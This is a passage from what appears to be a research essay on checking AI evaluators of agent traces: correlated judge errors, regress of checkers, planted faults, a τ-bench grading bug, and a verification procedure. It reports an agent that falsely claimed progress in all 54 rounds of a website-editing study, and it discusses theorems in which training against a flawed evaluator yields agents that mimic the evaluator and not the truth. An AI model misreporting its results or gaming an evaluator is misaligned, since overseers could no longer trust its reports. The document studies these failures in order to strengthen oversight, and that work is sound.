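- The agent makes a single kind of decision with a single reward, and its answer affects nothing else that influences the reward.
- The best way to answer depends on how the facts in the environment are distributed, so the agent has to learn about that environment. Even then, the theorem covers almost all such environments, not every one.
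- The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the agent makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.

The proof also relies on the agent having enough information to form correct beliefs. Actual language models satisfy these conditions only approximately.

A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not select between equally capable agents, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. This conclusion is weaker than the first theorem's because the method may also produce an honest agent.

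Neither theorem applies to the February trial, because Robertson didn't train the agents on the evaluator's scores. A reward based on TVD-MI would also need its own proof, because it depends on shared information, not on matching the evaluator's guess. The theorems become relevant if a developer trains agents to satisfy an evaluator with systematic blind spots. One agent could then report 45 days because it had misread the date, and another because it had learned that the evaluator expects that figure. Their reports might look identical, and comparing them would not show which agent knew the figure was wrong.

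### What mixed evaluators and better queries can do

Using evaluators from several model families is a limited remedy for shared mistakes if all of them are leading models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across providers, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five of these smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

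More independent judges didn't always vote more accurately. On the 400 pairs, the mixed group of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed group was right more often, 71.3 percent of the time compared with 68.0 percent.

Diversity among evaluators is more valuable when they write queries than when they vote. In a vote, one judge that notices the misread date loses to ten that don't. But evaluators can pool their queries, and a single query about the date is enough. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of writing it. At least one will write it 67 percent of the time if their chances are independent ($1-0.8^5$), but only 20 percent of the time if they all overlook the same things. A weaker model may also contribute many useless queries, but a person can delete those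 fairly quickly.

Evaluating a more varied group of agents could also help. If even one of 36 agents used the posting date, its median would differ from the others, and the evaluator could investigate the disagreement. Such a disagreement is more likely among agents from several model families and levels of ability than among Robertson's Claude agents.

Queries about method are more useful than queries about results for finding the cause of a mistake, if they are specific enough. "Did the agent count from the third review?" is about method but misses the misread date. One practical way to be more specific is to have a program list every data field that each agent's code uses, without asking a model which fields seem important. The edit date would appear on all 36 lists. Someone who knows the website could then spot the problem, although it would still count as agreement under W.

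The simplest precaution against superficial features is to report one score for presentation and another for the other ten queries. Each score would be noisier because it would use fewer queries. Coin tosses would produce an average of about 0.12 with ten queries, compared with 0.10 with fifteen. A researcher could also sort the queries by asking whether each answer would change if the analysis were wrong, but a query that nobody recognises as superficial would stay in the main score.

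*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a more formal method for biases that researchers can measure. The method measures how far a judge's scores move when, for example, the formatting of responses changes. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that such a change will rarely shift the final scores by more than a chosen amount. With four judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99 percent with the original rankings. The method aims for the verdict the same judge would have given without the bias, but Feuer and colleagues point out that this verdict may still be wrong. The formatting test would not detect a judge that misreads the date however the response is formatted, because its scores would not move.

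## Who checks the evaluator, and where does the checking stop?

Finding an evaluator's blind spots takes another observer, which may have blind spots of its own. In his October 2026 paper *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran argues that this regress has no natural end, because whoever runs an evaluation, human or machine, is also an agent with limits.

His argument starts from the idea that an agent can judge only the differences it can detect. An evaluator that can't distinguish code that uses the posting date from code that uses the edit date will give both the same verdict. Asking it what it misses doesn't help, because its answer also depends only on what it can distinguish. Only an observer that can distinguish more can find the evaluator's limit, and the same question applies to that observer. The verdicts don't reveal the limit either, since a trace that passes because the evaluator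 was too crude looks the same as one that passes because the trace was sound.

### Certainty and trust

The argument rules out certifying that an evaluator misses nothing, but Mahran also shows that a test can establish that an agent draws a particular distinction. Suppose an evaluator flags twenty traces whose code uses the edit date and passes the same traces when the code uses the posting date. It can then tell the two apart, which is a good reason to trust it about this mistake, whatever else it overlooks. So the regress rules out certainty, but it is a reason to distrust the evaluator only for someone who needs protection against every possible mistake, including those nobody has thought to test.

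The checker also doesn't have to be better than the evaluator overall. The judge in Mahran's example looks only at final answers, but it will catch an agent that follows the reasoning perfectly and misreads every 8 as a 3. Mahran proves that adding an observer lets a group distinguish more cases exactly when the new observer can tell apart two cases that no current member can. A text search for "45.3" can therefore correct a far more capable model that misread the figure, but ten copies of that model can't correct it if they all misread it the same way.

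### Reviews of reviews

A second agent can review an uncertain verdict, but whether this helps depends on what that agent sees. Suppose an evaluator flags 90 percent of faulty traces and passes 90 percent of sound ones, so its J is 0.8. A supervisor sees only the verdicts and overturns 10 percent of them at random. The supervisor then flags 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the faulty traces and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the sound ones, so J falls to 0.64. A second supervisor that reviews the first in the same way lowers J to 0.51.

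In general, if each level sees only the verdict below it, the J values multiply:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_1 \times J_2 \times \cdots \times J_k.$$

Here $J_1$ compares the first verdict with the truth, and each later $J$ compares a verdict with the one below it. The formula is exact for yes-or-no verdicts, even if a level errs more often in one direction than the other. A level without evidence of its own can do no better than repeat the verdict below it, which leaves J unchanged.

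A level that reads the trace itself escapes this limit. The table compares the two arrangements for evaluators that each have a J of 0.8:

| Number of evaluators | J if each sees only the verdict below | J if each reads the trace and the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The last column assumes independent errors, which leading models don't have. If the evaluators all made the same errors, it would stay at 0.80.

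Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a similar loss across three stages of a benchmark: generating the tasks, simulating the users that an agent talks to, and grading. If the stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of what makes a measurement valid, he multiplies these figures to conclude that at most 42 percent is left. He calls this a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, and it is much less well supported than the product of J values. His factors measure different things. The first compares two sets of tasks, while the third is a coefficient of agreement between a grader and a reference, so their product may not equal the validity of the whole benchmark. Errors at different stages might partly cancel, or they might reinforce each other if one company's models run every stage. The estimate is still a useful warning that three tolerable stages can produce a poor benchmark.

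### Known answers

The simplest outside check is for a person to label a random sample. Suppose someone compares 50 of the 540 entries in Robertson's response matrix with the traces and finds no errors. With 95 percent confidence, at most about 30 of the 540 are wrong. That limit is too high to support the excess of 0.010 in W, because 27 random errors would have about the same effect. Checking 150 entries without finding an error would lower the limit to about 10.

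Human labels are a good standard only where people agree. Caban cites one study in which two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, and another in which three psychiatrists rating responses about mental health agreed less than chance would predict on one measure. A sample labelled by one of those psychiatrists would reflect only that person's opinion.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues use known answers to check a succession of evaluators in a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Agents in this system rewrite their own code to get better scores, and the evaluators that score them change too. Each evaluator stays fixed until a checkpoint, when the system compares it with challengers on held-out examples with known answers. The system replaces the evaluator only if a cautious estimate of a challenger's accuracy is higher, and then erases every score the old evaluator gave.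 In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

Their results also show why agreement among reviewers couldn't serve as the check. Four automated reviewers accepted 2, 29, 43 and 81 percent of the papers by one of the system's writing agents. Comparing the reviewers with each other would not reveal which was closest to the truth. Known answers can help identify it, but only for the qualities they cover. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding other objectives while keeping the known answers as a guardrail.

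A planted fault has a known answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a finished trace. The number of faults a researcher needs depends on the catch rate they want to show. If an evaluator catches all of 20 planted faults, its catch rate for faults of that kind is at least 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, showing a rate of at least 95 percent takes about 60 faults without a miss, and 99 percent takes about 300. These figures assume that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, so they are probably optimistic. False alarms on sound traces still count against the evaluator.

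### Looking beyond the trace

Labels and planted faults test what an evaluator makes of a trace. Another option is to look at what the agent's work achieved. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website repeatedly to increase signups. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change:

- the agent's own report;
- the verdict of a stronger model that read the files, the change and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject any change without evidence of improvement;
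- the number of signups, from a simulator that the agent couldn't reach.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 percent of the changes did nothing or made things worse. The stronger model was a poor safeguard. Of the changes it accepted, 44 percent reduced signups, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. On a second task, where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same model accepted no false claims of progress. It did worse on the first task because the text didn't contain the evidence needed to judge the changes.

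The traces also can't show how long TMLR's authors really waited. Rerunning an agent's script shows that its figure came from the code, but code that reads the wrong date will produce the same wrong figure every time. To catch that mistake, someone would have to look up a few reviews and compare their dates with the ones in the data.

The website study is a small pilot, and Park and Choi wrote the formula that stands in for real visitors. It makes signups depend on features such as page size, the length of the text and the number of steps. Real visitors might respond differently, so this outside check also needs checking. The researchers did test one part of it by confirming before each run that their own computer could read a secret string on the simulator's network and that the agent couldn't.

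### Checks without known answers

NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* demonstrates a software package that estimates graders' accuracy from their votes alone, and claims to escape the "infinite chain" of checkers. Three older models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, looked for errors in 281 solutions to arithmetic problems. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns. If the graders' errors are independent, the frequencies of these patterns give seven equations for seven unknowns: the share of faulty solutions, and each grader's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones. The package solves the equations, and the notebook compares the results with the real accuracies:

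| Grader | Faulty solutions caught, real | Estimated | Sound solutions passed, real | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 8.9% | 8.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral | 11.0% | 13.4% | 97.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.0% | 92.8% | 47.7% | 49.6% |

The estimates are close. The one above 100 percent is also useful because it shows that the errors weren't perfectly independent, which majority voting wouldn't reveal.

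But the method doesn't fully escape the chain of checks, because its equations have two mirror-image solutions and the notebook uses the known answers to choose between them. The choice matters a great deal here because two of the three graders missed most of the errors. At least two graders reported an error in only 45 of the 281 graded solutions, or 16 percent, while 84 percent actually contained one.

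The check can also miss errors. If three graders make exactly the same mistakes, their votes always match, so the equations have a consistent solution in which every grader is right 100 percent of the time. A shared misreading of the review dates would therefore go undetected.

The No-Data Algorithm, from de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests a single evaluator through challenges. It requires a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the right label. For each item, the evaluator has to produce a similar item and a label. A verifier that knows the rubric then picks one of two checks at random. One is whether each part of the original has a counterpart in the new item that meets the same criteria. The other is whether the two items as wholes get the same answers on the rubric. De Wynter argues that an evaluator without the knowledge it claims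 survives $r$ rounds with probability $(1/4)^r$, or 1 in 64 for three rounds. (An evaluator that could always prepare for one of the two checks would survive each round half the time, so the bound seems to require that it also needs some luck with the check it prepared for.)

In an experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree passed the challenges on every item of the kind it had learned, but on only 5 percent of items that followed a different rubric. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rates were 81 and 28 percent. The success rate therefore helped show which task each evaluator knew.

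If nobody knows the true rubric, a user can substitute one, but as de Wynter points out, the resulting trust is relative to that substitute. For Robertson's evaluator, the substitute would be its own 15 queries. The challenges might show that the evaluator doesn't understand those queries, but not that a query about the posting date is missing.

### Fixed tests have faults too

Replacing the agent with ordinary code does not end the regress, because code that behaves predictably can still be wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that checks an answer about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris", and so would also accept an answer that denied Paris was the capital. In one study he cites, this sort of matching agreed with human graders hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.05), while a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.57.

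Errors can also arise when two programs that each look correct are used together. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and update a database. To grade an agent, the benchmark's reward function runs the reference solution on the same database and compares the result with what the agent left there. The function returns the right verdict but doesn't restore the agent's version of the database. Chen's program scored each finished session again. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so the program compared that result with itself.

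In the recorded scores, 4,194 of 4,320 sessions counted as leaving the database in the right state. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate dropped from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 points, and the losses were uneven enough to change which agent ranked first. The benchmark's own program doesn't take the second reading, so this error doesn't affect the scores it produces.

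Chen found the problem with eight simple checks. Five concern the state of the system. For example, scoring a session must not change the database, and scoring it twice must give the same verdict. The other three use known answers. A session in which the agent did nothing useful must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative wording must pass. He then tested the checks by inserting seven kinds of defect into the reward function. The checks caught every kind, and 54 of 57 individual variants, with no false alarms on the repaired function. The three misses were the same variant in three settings. The approach didn't carry over to a second benchmark, so each new one may need some engineering first.

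In this audit, each layer of checking was simpler than the one it checked. A person can't easily verify thousands of sessions by eye, but can compare a database before and after a function call. This suggests that checking can reasonably stop when a person can inspect the last check directly and the mistakes another check would likely prevent don't justify the effort.

### A procedure for users

The form of the queries affects how easy they are to check. Caban and three language models independently answered questions about 55 papers. Their answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the study. *Learning to judge* (2026) reports that when models write and apply their own rubrics, the criteria are easy to interpret but the scoring becomes less reliable on factual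 material.

Caban's models also had to quote a sentence as evidence for each answer, and a program that searched the papers for these quotations couldn't find 8 to 10 percent of them. This check is easy to run and also works for traces.

Before the evaluator reads anything, the user should:

1. Write down the decision that the measurement will inform and the mistakes that would change it.
2. Write a few queries from the task specification alone, with the correct answer beside each, such as "Did the agent count from the third review? It should have."
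3. Test the scoring program on cases with obvious results, including an empty trace, a correct one and a matrix of coin tosses. Score each case twice and in a different order.
4. Set some traces aside and plant faults and harmless changes in copies of them.

While the evaluator designs its queries, the user should:

5. Ask it to state, for each query, which answer would be a problem and why. A query with no bad answer may still describe the group, but it shouldn't count towards a score for reliability.
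6. Add queries from a model in another family and from a person who knows the data source, and then freeze the list.

Once the queries are final, the user should:

7. Let code answer the queries about exact values, and require a quotation for every other answer. A program can check that each quotation exists, and a person should read a sample to see whether it supports the answer.
8. Count how many planted faults and harmless changes the queries flag, separately for each kind.
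9. Rerun the code from a few traces, including some from the majority, and compare a handful of raw records with the original source.
10. Score every trace again if the evaluator or the queries change.

For Robertson's trial, most of these steps would take a few hours. Planting the faults would probably take longest.

### Which checks does each use need?

| Use | Checks needed | Reasons to stop |
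|---|---|---|
| Finding disagreements | A person opens traces on each side of the disagreement | The traces don't support the evaluator's answers |
| Ranking agents | The same, plus several tasks, planted faults in every agent's traces, and evaluators from different model families | The evaluator misses more faults for some agents than for others, or a different evaluator reverses the order |
| Approving deployment | The same, plus outcomes in the world and enough planted faults of each serious kind | The evaluator misses a serious fault, or nobody can check the outcomes |

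Finding disagreements requires the least of the evaluator, because it only has to suggest where to look. When it reports that five agents used a different starting date, a person can confirm this within minutes. A false lead wastes a little time, and a missed disagreement leaves the user no worse off than before, provided nobody treats the lack of a report as evidence that there is no problem.

A ranking needs more, because nobody will open every trace behind it. An error that affected all agents equally would leave the order unchanged, but Chen found that a single scoring fault could lower some agents' scores by 10 points more than others'. Step 8 therefore has to cover each agent separately. Robertson's trial had one task and no planted faults, so by this standard it supports the split between starting dates but not a ranking of the 36 agents.

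A decision to deploy usually rests on the claim that serious faults are rare, which only a large number of tests can support. Agreement between graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is a minimum requirement. Caban takes a threshold of 0.67 for exploratory work from Krippendorff's guidance, and proposes 0.70 for scoring safety or bias and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. A fixed program used as a grader always agrees with itself, so a user should apply the threshold to its agreement with people who have examined the same cases.
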